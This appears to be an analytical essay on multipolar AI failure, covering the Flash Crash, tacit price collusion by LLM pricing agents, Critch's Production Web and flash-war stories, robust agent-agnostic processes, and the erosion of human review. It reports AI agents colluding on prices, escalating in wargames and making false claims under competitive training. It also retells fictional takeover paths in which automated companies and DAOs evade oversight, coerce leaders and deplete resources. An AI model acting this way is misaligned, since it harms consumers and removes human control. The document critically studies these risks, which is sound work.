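The pause may not have ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, were increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the delays were a cause or a symptom of the crash, and whether the pause was necessary but not sufficient to end it.

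The crash was opaque in a fairly mild sense. Everyone could see prices falling, but nobody could explain why at the time, and experts still disagreed years later despite detailed records of orders and trades. One reason, which Aldrich and colleagues emphasise, is that analysts cannot see the trading programs' code or rerun the day.

It is less clear whether a single system was responsible. On the official account, the fund's choice of program was decisive, and a slower one might have prevented the crash. But a sale of this size could do so much damage only in a fragile market. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available offers to investors who trade on what companies are worth. Better judgement at one fund would not change that ratio.

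### Circuit breakers after 2010

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading automatically after a large price move. The US already had circuit breakers for the whole market in May 2010, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them. In June the SEC approved separate circuit breakers for each stock in the S&P 500, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds. Because the rule covered every exchange, none risked losing business to a rival by halting first, so competition gave them no reason to weaken it.

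Some index futures also have price limits. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) lists these as 7, 13 and 20% for falls during the day and 5% in either direction overnight. The SEC and CFTC can also suspend trading, within legal limits.

Markets have used these safeguards repeatedly. Circuit breakers halted the entire US stock market four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The data company Databento records that the announcement of a pause in US tariffs on 9 April 2025 set off several automatic pauses in index futures. Circuit breakers give people time to respond to a crash, but they do not remove the conditions that produce one, and sudden price swings have continued. US government bonds had one in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be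 part of a "new normal".

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Unlike a crash, harm from automated pricing could go unnoticed for years, because overcharged customers see only an ordinary price. Economists worry about autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes as prices or profits above the competitive level that learning programs or AI produce without anyone designing them to collude. This can happen even if the programs do not communicate.

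Firms can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to respond to a price cut. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $10,000 a week at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $15,000 in the first week. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn $6,000 a week until they return to the high price. The first station gains $5,000 from the cut but loses $4,000 in each week of the price war, so the cut is profitable only if the price war ends after one week.

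A 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues tested simple pricing programs in a simulated market where firms repeatedly set prices at the same time. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how well each action works in each situation and updates those estimates by trial and error. Given enough time, they settled on prices above the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them again.

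Researchers have doubted whether this could happen in real markets, for two main reasons. First, the programs need long and costly training. A program that changed its price once a day and needed 100,000 rounds to learn would take about 274 years. It could practise in a simulation first, but then what it learned would depend on how closely the simulation matched the real market. Second, competitors can easily exploit such programs once a firm starts using them, which would discourage firms from adopting them.

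There is some evidence from real markets, however. Fish and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu as support for the concern. That study compared profit margins where one or both of two rival stations had adopted pricing software. The comparison is useful because better demand prediction should help a station whatever its rival does, while collusion requires both stations. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that jobs in AI pricing had grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. The markup finding is weaker evidence of collusion, since firms with more room to raise prices may be more likely to buy the software, and better information about customers can raise markups even without a rival.

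### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the first objection because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two firms that each left pricing to a language model. They instructed each model in everyday terms to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation, or that its competitor was also a computer. After each round, each model saw both firms' prices and the demand for its own product, but the models could not exchange messages.

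The models quickly arrived at prices and profits above the competitive level, and small changes in their instructions affected how large the gap was. One version of the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones and brought profits close to what a monopolist controlling both firms would have earned. A manager could easily write either version without meaning to raise prices.

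Fish and colleagues investigated why the models kept prices high. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price, and those with the first set of instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. The researchers rewound some sessions to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because only the reasoning changed.

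The results held up when Fish and colleagues added random noise or gave the two firms unequal demand or different pricing programs. They also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the original experiments. In a related experiment, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models decided how much of several products to make and ended up dividing the market between themselves.

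Human managers sometimes behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers tended to undercut competitors and earned less. The models may therefore be doing what a skilled manager would do. If so, the danger is that software would make this skill cheap and widely available, including in markets where less skilled managers had been keeping prices down.

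The experiments still leave out much of a real market. Collusion is much easier to sustain between two firms than among twenty, and high profits attract newcomers who can undercut existing firms. But Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have already adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Their use of these tools does not mean that their prices are collusive.

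Regulators have a difficult task because competition law mainly covers agreements between firms, and here there may be none. Reading the instructions may not help much either, since harmless-looking ones can produce high prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. They also cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat it as a signal to competitors. That advice may be good for clients, but it makes the market harder for outsiders to understand.

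### Narrow systems that people could stop

Both kinds of market show that automated systems can jointly produce a bad result while each does roughly what its owner asked, and that the people involved may struggle to see why. This supports the first two links of the argument for multipolar failure, though the evidence is clearer for opacity than for competition wearing down oversight. Neither market supports the last two links. The programs could only trade or set prices, they depended on people for electricity, computers and customers, and they could not resist being switched off.

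The exchange was also unusually easy to halt. Every E-mini trade passed through one computer system in Chicago, which the exchange controlled, and a five-second pause in futures trading does not interrupt the supply of food or other necessities. Officials could also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades after the market closed. An economy of automated companies would have no single system that all transactions pass through. Cancelling a trade is also much easier than reversing the effects of medicines that patients have already taken or reopening a factory that closed a year ago.

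The safeguards of 2010 worked on systems with one narrow task, in a market whose operator could stop everyone at once. No one can stop all automated pricing that way, but a shop can go back to setting its own prices as long as someone there still knows how. It might lose some profit, and a shop with competitors has a reason not to go first. Language models can also do much more than set prices, and researchers have begun to test groups of AI agents that trade, share resources and run businesses.

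## The Production Web stories of 2021

People can switch off trading and pricing programs because those programs depend on them. On 31 March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes, in four versions, how a network of automated companies that trade with one another could stop needing human input. He called this network the Production Web.

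The stories are short fiction and contain no data. They are useful mainly because they are specific enough for a reader to ask what would have to be true for each step to lead to the next.

### The main story

Version 1a begins with software that helps managers.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies turn it into "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflows, messages and personal relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff by itself and even settle some conflicts between colleagues.
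2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that automate little of their decision-making fall behind, so all of them come under pressure to adopt it.
3. The most automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. A small economy of trades grows up among them.
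4. These companies supply materials, real estate, construction and utilities. New "precision manufacturing" companies join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together they can operate without input from any company outside the network.
5. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the network's companies. The workers receive very generous retirement packages.
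6. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Auditors can learn little without a trail of payments in ordinary money, and governments struggle to find out how the companies produce so much so cheaply.
7. Worried board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
8. Nobody can make a convincing legal case against the companies, because they sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices.
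9. People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with people's basic needs, and nobody can stop them.
10. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and less and less of their activity benefits people. Farmland, drinking water, oxygen and other things that humans need and machines don't gradually run out, until humans can no longer survive.

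The fourth step adds the suppliers that were missing from the loop of steel and mining robots in Alexander's ascended economy.

Andrew Critch described each company's objective loosely as "maximizing production" in its industry. The actual objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that were trained to produce good business practices early in the software boom. A system trained to fill orders from human customers might, for instance, fill orders from other machines just as readily. The main dispute about the story became whether this simply means that the companies' AI is misaligned.

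### Engineers, banks and autonomous organisations

In version 1b, automation begins with engineering. The first products are coding assistants, which write software from plain-language instructions and sometimes replace a company's chief technology officer. Some companies use them to create negotiation software. One company later develops software that decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistants. The rest of the story is the same.

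In version 1c, banks and governments keep up with the companies for longer. Some banks automate themselves to handle the flow of transactions, and the companies move their accounts there. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and these countries' exports and supply of goods boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch used the similarity between these versions to argue that the outcome does not depend on which job or institution gives way first.

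Version 1d, which Critch also called a "flash economy", is much faster. It begins when a fictional company, CoinMart, releases free software that bargains in ordinary language, to get people to use its new digital currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and make payments through programs instead of managers. The DAOs search the web for profitable deals between companies, arrange them by email and take a cut.

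There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can deal very reliably with human institutions, including the stock market, and can infer private information. Some run anonymous news sites that leak facts about companies, which makes those companies more willing to do business with the DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. They also hire mining, construction and robotics companies to build mines, factories and large, well-defended facilities.

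In the second half of the first year, a rich DAO starts giving away houses. Ten carpenters with robots can finish a house in six hours, and 100,000 carpenters produce 10,000 houses a day. Robots then replace the carpenters and raise the rate to 100,000 houses a day. Automated farms feed people for free, and homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive cars and yachts. Hardly anyone wants to stop this. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to comply.

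Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If nothing slowed this growth, and each factory covered one hectare, the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth in about two weeks. In the story, these events take months, so shortages of material or energy presumably slow the growth. Critch thought competitors were more likely than a single power to build such factories, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. He also noted a strong resemblance to Philip K. Dick's 1955 story *Autofac*.

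### What each link assumes

Each step in version 1a rests on at least one assumption that Critch did not argue for in detail.

| Link | Assumption |
|---|---|
| 1. Management software | The software judges people and business well enough for managers to stop checking it |
| 2. Pressure to adopt | Automated companies win business quickly, and habit, loyalty or law cannot protect the others |
| 3. Trade among automated companies | Speed matters more in a deal than trust between people |
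| 4. Self-sufficiency | Robots can mine, build, repair and generate power without any part or service from outside |
| 5. Replacement of staff | Machines do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and no law requires a company to keep some people |
| 6. Payments without a trail | Regulators cannot read the payments or cannot work out their purpose |
| 7. Confused boards | No report, audit or test can tell directors what their company is doing |
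| 8. No legal case | Courts look mainly at prices, and legislators leave the law as it is |
| 9. No way to stop | Defences and dependence are both in place before people agree to act |
| 10. Depletion (weakest) | The companies keep growing, and nothing makes them leave people enough food, water and air |

Assumptions of this kind need different sorts of evidence. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* examines seven scenarios, including the Production Web and the flash economy, for the human decisions they require, the strength of the competitive pressures and the capabilities the AI systems must have. Engineers can test whether robots can run a mine unaided, but judging whether legislators would leave the law alone while this happened requires evidence about politics.

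The links up to the missing legal case explain how people could lose oversight, and most have some precedent. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey of ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, rates Critch's story highly for plausibility because society already has similar problems without advanced AI, such as with fossil fuel companies. The comparison fits companies that do harm while supplying something people want. It does not support the idea that companies could become self-sufficient, since an oil company still needs workers and customers, and governments can refuse it permission to drill.

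Self-sufficiency is the most doubtful step in the explanation of how people lose oversight. A network that can build almost anything still has to get its first computer chips, bearings and chemicals from somewhere, and the makers of those have suppliers of their own. If even one essential part comes only from a factory that people run, those people can refuse to sell it. They keep this leverage until the network can make the part itself or has stored enough to last while it learns how. Critch gives only one sentence to the precision manufacturing companies, which must solve this problem for thousands of parts.

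The switch to digital currency is also less convincing than it first appears. Many digital currencies record every payment in a public ledger, so an auditor might see more there than in a bank's private accounts, although the ledger does not usually show who owns an account or what a payment was for. Version 1c avoids this problem because its regulators do ask what the money is for, but competition between countries weakens the rules anyway. This makes it the stronger account, although it requires governments to value growth so much that no important one holds out.

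On the missing legal case, Critch pointed out that courts use the consumer welfare standard as a guide to antitrust policy. Under this standard, courts mainly consider whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for instance through higher prices or worse products, and mostly leave aside damage to a community or to other people's water supply. But a state can use other laws to ration water, refuse planning permission or require a human signature on large contracts, however cheap the goods are. The story therefore depends on the state not passing or enforcing such laws. Free houses and cheap goods would help explain why voters didn't demand them.

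### From lost oversight to extinction

People could lose oversight in all these ways and still live comfortably. They would own shares in companies they did not understand, much as most shareholders do today, and receive more goods than before. The story leads from there to extinction only through the last two links, which Critch covered in only three sentences in version 1a.

In version 1a, nobody can stop the companies because people depend on them and because the companies can defend themselves. The dependence follows from the earlier steps, since people who get their food from automated farms will hesitate to shut those farms down. But the earlier steps don't explain the defence. A company that wants to produce as much as possible has reason to keep thieves out of its warehouses, but it would need weapons to hold off an army, and Critch does not explain where they come from or why a government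 would allow a construction company to have them.

Version 1c offers a better explanation, which is that people who depend on the companies would resist a shutdown. Governments already find it hard to close a polluting factory that employs a whole town. In version 1d, the DAOs commission the defences themselves. This explains the defences but changes the kind of danger, because software that buys off opponents and sends armed drones to heads of state is actively undermining human control. Critch's slower versions leave more unexplained, but they are more useful as stories of passive loss of control.

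Resource depletion is the weakest step in the story. As farmland and drinking water grew scarce, food and water would become expensive, and low prices would no longer rule out a legal case. People would also notice that something was wrong long before they starved. For the story to hold, the companies must therefore become impossible to stop while goods are still cheap, so that by the time people notice the shortages, it is too late to act.

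Critch also does not explain why companies that fed people would stop. At the start of the story, people hold money and shares, and a company can profit by growing food for them. By the end, the companies have "no further need" to appease humans, which implies that human money and property have stopped mattering to them, but the story does not describe this change happening. Digital currencies could be part of the answer, if the companies trade in a currency that few people hold, but the companies' owners would still have a claim to their earnings. The critics of 2021 focused on this gap.

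The physical side of the ending requires an enormous amount of industry. Burning fuel at today's rate would take tens of thousands of years to use up the oxygen in the air. Farmland and fresh water would run short far sooner, which may be why Critch listed them first. Growth could shorten these times considerably, since an industry that doubled in size every two years would be about a thousand times larger after twenty. But the story depends on that growth continuing even as the companies sell less and less to people, and the only reason Critch gives is their trained tendency to produce.

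Even if the companies did not deplete the resources humans need to survive, the story could still end in multipolar failure, with humanity living on whatever land and water the companies left. This ending requires much weaker assumptions than extinction does, but it still depends on the companies becoming self-sufficient and impossible to stop.

### If companies are slow to automate

*Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* includes Adam Shimi's review of Critch's post. Shimi thought the post was one of the most important ever written on how AI could end in disaster, and he had asked everyone he mentored in alignment research to study it. But he found some of its assumptions unconvincing, mainly the assumption of efficiency. In nearly all the scenarios, a large part of the economy can make the most efficient change and always does. Companies replace a job as soon as software can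 do it, and automated banks take over as soon as ordinary ones fall behind.

Real companies often don't behave like this. A large one with loyal customers or little competition can stay inefficient for decades, which economists call slack. Customers may object to dealing with a company that has no staff, and some will leave. Even a company that wants to automate is slowed by old computer systems, long contracts and managers who don't want to eliminate their own jobs.

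How much this matters depends on how large an advantage automation brings. Suppose fully automated companies produce 1% of an economy's output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's rises by the same percentage each year. The table shows how long they take to reach 50% of all output and then 90%.

| Yearly rise in the ratio | Years to reach half | Years to reach nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
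| 50% | 11 | 17 |
| 20% | 25 | 37 |
| 5% | 94 | 139 |
| 2% | 232 | 343 |

At 50% a year, a government that takes ten years to pass and enforce a new law would act just before automated companies reached half the economy. At 5%, it could try several laws, see which worked and still have time. Slack and customer backlash could therefore make automation an ordinary regulatory problem rather than an emergency, even without stopping it.

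Version 1d fails if adoption is slower, because it requires almost every major company to make deals with the DAOs within 150 days. Slower adoption weakens the other versions much less. If automated companies keep their advantage, they will eventually dominate in every row of the table, and managers who refuse to adopt the software only delay this. A change that takes forty years may also alarm nobody, and by the end of it the experienced managers will have retired, like the hospital pharmacists.

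Partial adoption is a greater problem for Critch's argument than slow adoption. The table assumes that the advantage never runs out, but automated companies might take over the easy parts of an economy and then stall where customers, unions or regulators insist on people. The Production Web can do without restaurants or schools, but it must control materials, real estate, construction and utilities to become self-sufficient. Competition is weak in several of these sectors. An electricity supplier is often a local monopoly with prices set by a regulator, so it can survive for a long time without being efficient. Buying and building on land requires permits from public officials, who keep their jobs even if an office in another city works faster.

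Shimi expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. Competition between countries, as in version 1c, could help if a country with slow permits and expensive electricity loses its industry to one that automates both. Automated companies might also buy electricity suppliers or build their own power stations. But a fuller version of the story would have to show this happening in every sector the network depends on, because people who still run its power supply can shut the network down.

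## Robust agent-agnostic processes: explaining the outcome by structure

The versions of the Production Web story differ in who automates first and which institutions fall behind, but they all end the same way. Critch wanted readers to notice this more than any detail of the plot. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* introduces the concept of a RAAP to explain it: a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps, and that resumes after a disturbance to one of them.

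### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it needs someone to lead but not any particular person. The people in front choose the route and the people behind follow, but who is in front can change several times on the way.

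A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A concert can resume after a power cut, but not with a different singer. A human pyramid can use almost anyone in the bottom row, but it collapses if one of those people walks away. A harmful process with both properties is hard to stop, because replacing or interrupting a participant achieves little.

Critch pointed out that if you want to keep one person from going to the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her to leave her friends. Similarly, he thought aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. A bank that would lose money by keeping its human reviewers might still welcome a rule requiring every bank to keep them.

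He also offered an informal definition for readers who would like to think of the process itself as an agent. An agent *R* is a RAAP running on host agents *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ if:

- the boundary between *R* and its environment cuts across the boundaries of the host agents, and
- *R* tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with its implementation at the level of one host.

The process includes only part of each host. Competition between firms, for example, includes managers' pricing decisions but not their home lives. The definition covers robustness better than it covers agent-agnosticism, because neither of its conditions requires that a different agent could take over a host's role.

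Critch advised against using this definition to read his stories because he thought treating the process as an agent would cause more confusion than it was worth. For example, people might ask what competition wants, when it doesn't want anything.

### Roles and rules

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, commented (as tkgilbert) that it applies where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents who fill them. Someone investigating a market would then ask whether it has monopolies, whether firms are likely to capture their regulators and whether workers have unions.

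Critch linked the concept to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce a desired result. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder, whoever she is, does best by bidding what the item is worth to her. If the structure of an interaction can make a harmful process more likely, preventing that process partly means choosing better rules.

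He also borrowed from sociology the idea of a field, a social arena whose structure explains people's motives and behaviour better than free choice or chance does. In his summary, "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs". For example, if the law lets lenders keep the profits from faster decisions without paying for the errors, lending could become an industry where ambitious managers compete on speed, and human review could gradually disappear.

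### The control loop

Critch argued that if a process is robust, some control loop probably keeps it going, meaning feedback that returns the process to its course. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, no matter who opened the window.

In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure to produce, which favours faster production methods and eliminates slower ones, including those that rely on people. If companies automate management first, their human engineers become the slowest part of the business, and rivals that also automate engineering pull ahead. If companies automate engineering first, the managers become the slowest part. Banks can either automate or lose business to automated rivals, and either way software ends up handling the money. One could therefore predict the spread of automation without knowing which jobs will go first.

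Competitive pressure can work by imitation, when managers see rivals earning more and copy them, or by selection, when managers refuse to copy them and their firm loses customers and shrinks. Selection is harder to escape because it affects even a firm whose owners would rather earn less than automate, but it requires rivals that can take the firm's customers.

Critch suggested that building tightly coupled systems is itself a RAAP. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems of this kind. Engineers often fix a problem in such a system by adding another tight coupling. For instance, a factory that keeps no spare parts needs deliveries at exact times, so its suppliers may need software that reroutes lorries within seconds.

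### Two flash wars

In *Flash War*, Critch's other main example, countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the weapons of foreign powers, hoping to deter an attack by the other.

In version 1a, both countries set their systems to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, teams of people monitor the systems, but the teams have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, with the same result.

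Both versions rest on the same process, in which countries deter major threats with major threats. Critch accepted that one could also call these wars accidents, and that more reliable detection systems would make them less likely. But a false alarm is so dangerous only because both countries have committed themselves to annihilation. He thought a slower war would give people more chances to make peace, though it could still kill everyone if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier autonomous weapons.

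The two versions are weaker evidence of agent-agnosticism than they appear, because the people in version 1b do exactly what the software does in version 1a, and real people might not. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Both versions also describe a single malfunction rather than a control loop. The loop would have to be in the preceding years, when each country's threats give the other a reason to maintain its own, even under a new leader who would prefer to disarm.

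*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports simulated crises in which language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly during the simulations. Replacing one model with another therefore didn't change the general direction.

Replacing people with models made more difference. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed broadly but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The models in both studies are now old. The comparisons are evidence only about agent-agnosticism, not about robustness, which depends on whether escalation resumes after someone interrupts it.

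### How human review could disappear

Critch did not set out a method for finding RAAPs, but his comparisons suggest a procedure:

1. Name the outcome and say when it should have happened.
2. Vary who carries out each step, and check whether the outcome changes.
3. Find the feedback that restores the course after a disturbance.
4. Find what would weaken that feedback.

For the hundred firms that each profit from dropping human review, the outcome might be that within ten years nobody at these firms checks AI decisions carefully enough to catch errors. This wording covers firms that still employ reviewers who no longer do much.

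Different people could bring this about. A board might dismiss the reviewers to save money. If it keeps them, the reviewers might stop paying attention, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". AI agents produce more than people can check, and repeated requests for approval tire the reviewers, who eventually approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

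For the firms, the feedback is the profit from dropping review. Suppose all 100 firms have dropped it, and a campaign then persuades 40 of them to bring it back. The campaign disturbs the process, but the feedback remains because each of the 40 could still gain $2.95 million a year by dropping review again.

The reviewers face a different incentive, which *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses mathematically. In the model, the AI makes an error with probability *p*. A reviewer who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches the error with probability *q*(*e*), at a personal cost of *c*(*e*). The firm cannot observe effort, so it pays for correct answers.

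For example, let *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, and suppose the reviewer cares only about average pay minus the cost of effort. If the firm pays *R* for each correct answer, effort adds *Rpe* to the reviewer's expected pay, and the reviewer's best choice is *e* = *Rp*, up to a maximum of 1. To get half effort, the firm must pay 5 per correct answer if the AI errs in 10% of cases, 50 if it errs in 1%, and 500 if it errs in 0.1%. As the AI improves, a lazy reviewer is right almost as often as a careful one, so the firm must pay more to make care worthwhile. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends only on accuracy and rises with it must grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly than in this example.

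Even motivated reviewers can lose their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn from its failures, and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. If *φ* and *γ* are equal, an AI that fails in 10% of cases requires people to work on 91% of cases, and a 1% failure rate raises that to 99%. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine cases in ten, which would eliminate most of the time savings expected from AI.

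This result depends on people learning only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct answer teaches them half as much as dealing with a failure, the required share at a 10% failure rate falls from 91% to about 65%. A firm would still have to give up a lot of speed, but much less than at 91%.

Planted errors can weaken the feedback that acts on reviewers. Yin and colleagues propose giving reviewers some wrong AI answers and paying a bonus for each one they correct. In the simple example, if the firm plants errors in 5% of cases and pays a bonus of 10, reviewers make half effort however reliable the AI is, and bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per case. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. It also works only if the firm wants careful review, so it doesn't stop a firm from dropping review altogether. Preventing that would require fining the firm or making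 it pay for more of the damage its errors cause.

Partial review may reduce harm without ending it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a shopping platform and its sellers learn to exploit customers' AI shopping agents. The joint harm fell from 37.1% to 33.7% when customers overrode 10% of the agents' recommendations and chose the best product themselves, and to 15.1% when they overrode half. The agents were vulnerable because a product's position in a list influenced their choice, and correcting that bias would be more effective than having customers check the recommendations.

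### Changing the agents or the pressure

Correcting the shopping agents' bias is what Critch called an agent-focused intervention. He described two ways to explain a catastrophe like the Production Web. On the agent-focused view, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. On the agent-agnostic view, competitive pressure led to processes that gradually ended human control and then human existence. Critch compared these views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body in different ways.

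An agent-focused intervention might ensure that all agents strongly prefer not to marginalize people or cause their extinction. An agent-agnostic intervention might reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

Critch considered both kinds valuable and "arguably necessary". Among the hundred firms, changing the agents might not be enough. If conscience leads 99 owners to keep their reviewers but one owner drops them, that owner could use the extra profit to lower prices or buy up competitors. Reducing the pressure might not be enough either, because a shopping agent that favours whatever is listed first could still make bad choices in a market with little competition. Critch acknowledged that more work was needed to establish how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince the people affected that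 a new arrangement was more cooperative.

He did not think every RAAP was harmful. He endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to develop regulatory solutions, which could help regulation keep up with the technology. He also admired high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. In air traffic control, for instance, a controller who goes home hands her aircraft over to a colleague, so the routine is much less fragile than a safeguard that depends on one conscientious official.

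### Testing the concept

A claim that an outcome will occur whoever takes part, and in whatever order they act, can be hard to disprove. If human review survives for ten years, a believer in the process can always say that it will disappear in twenty. The claim therefore needs to give a date for the outcome. A process is not robust if it fails to return to its course within the stated time, and it is not agent-agnostic if replacing one participant permanently changes the result. In the Production Web, the claim would fail if one supplier of an essential part refused to automate and nobody could replace that supplier.

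Critch's stories alone cannot establish robustness. He wrote versions 1b and 1c by editing version 1a and chose to keep its ending. He suggested that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. That may be true, but it only shows what those readers believe. A harder test would be to let sceptics choose the disturbances, such as a large country banning automated banks, and then ask whether the story still ends the same way.

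One commenter asked for a study of a single RAAP, covering its cause, the empirical evidence that it exists, and its effect on different threats. Later research has addressed parts of this request, mostly with formal models and laboratory experiments.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which every firm gains by automating, no matter what the others do, but together they destroy demand they all depend on. No voluntary agreement to limit layoffs can last, because each firm would profit by breaking it. The problem is worst in industries with many competitors and very capable AI. Because all the firms in the model are alike, swapping one for another could not change the outcome, so the model assumes agent-agnosticism and cannot test it.

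*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The competitors differ only in their patience, and a catastrophe would harm all of them, whoever caused it. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing it 20, and the risk of catastrophe takes 50 off both. Winning is still better by 80, so the risk doesn't affect when anyone chooses to deploy, however patient they are. This reasoning would fail if a competitor could make the catastrophe less likely by waiting.

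An experiment with people gives some support to Gilbert's emphasis on roles. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played the role of companies racing in pairs. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player ahead at the end won a prize but could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90% depending on the group.

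Contrary to the preregistered predictions, players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

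A player's situation thus predicted behaviour better than their attitude to risk. But people whose first choice was unsafe were more likely to make unsafe choices later, which suggests that differences between players still matter. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't establish causes. They also kept the competitive structure the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether weaker competition would have made people more careful.

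In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) put two small language models, Qwen and Llama, under the same competitive pressure by training them to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over a simulated audience. Harmful content, such as false claims about products, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm.

The exception was disinformation on social media. With one training method, Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while Qwen's rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same pressure brought the models closer together, as one would expect if it pushed every model towards a common level. But with only two models this could easily be chance, and the gap between them widened for populist rhetoric in elections.

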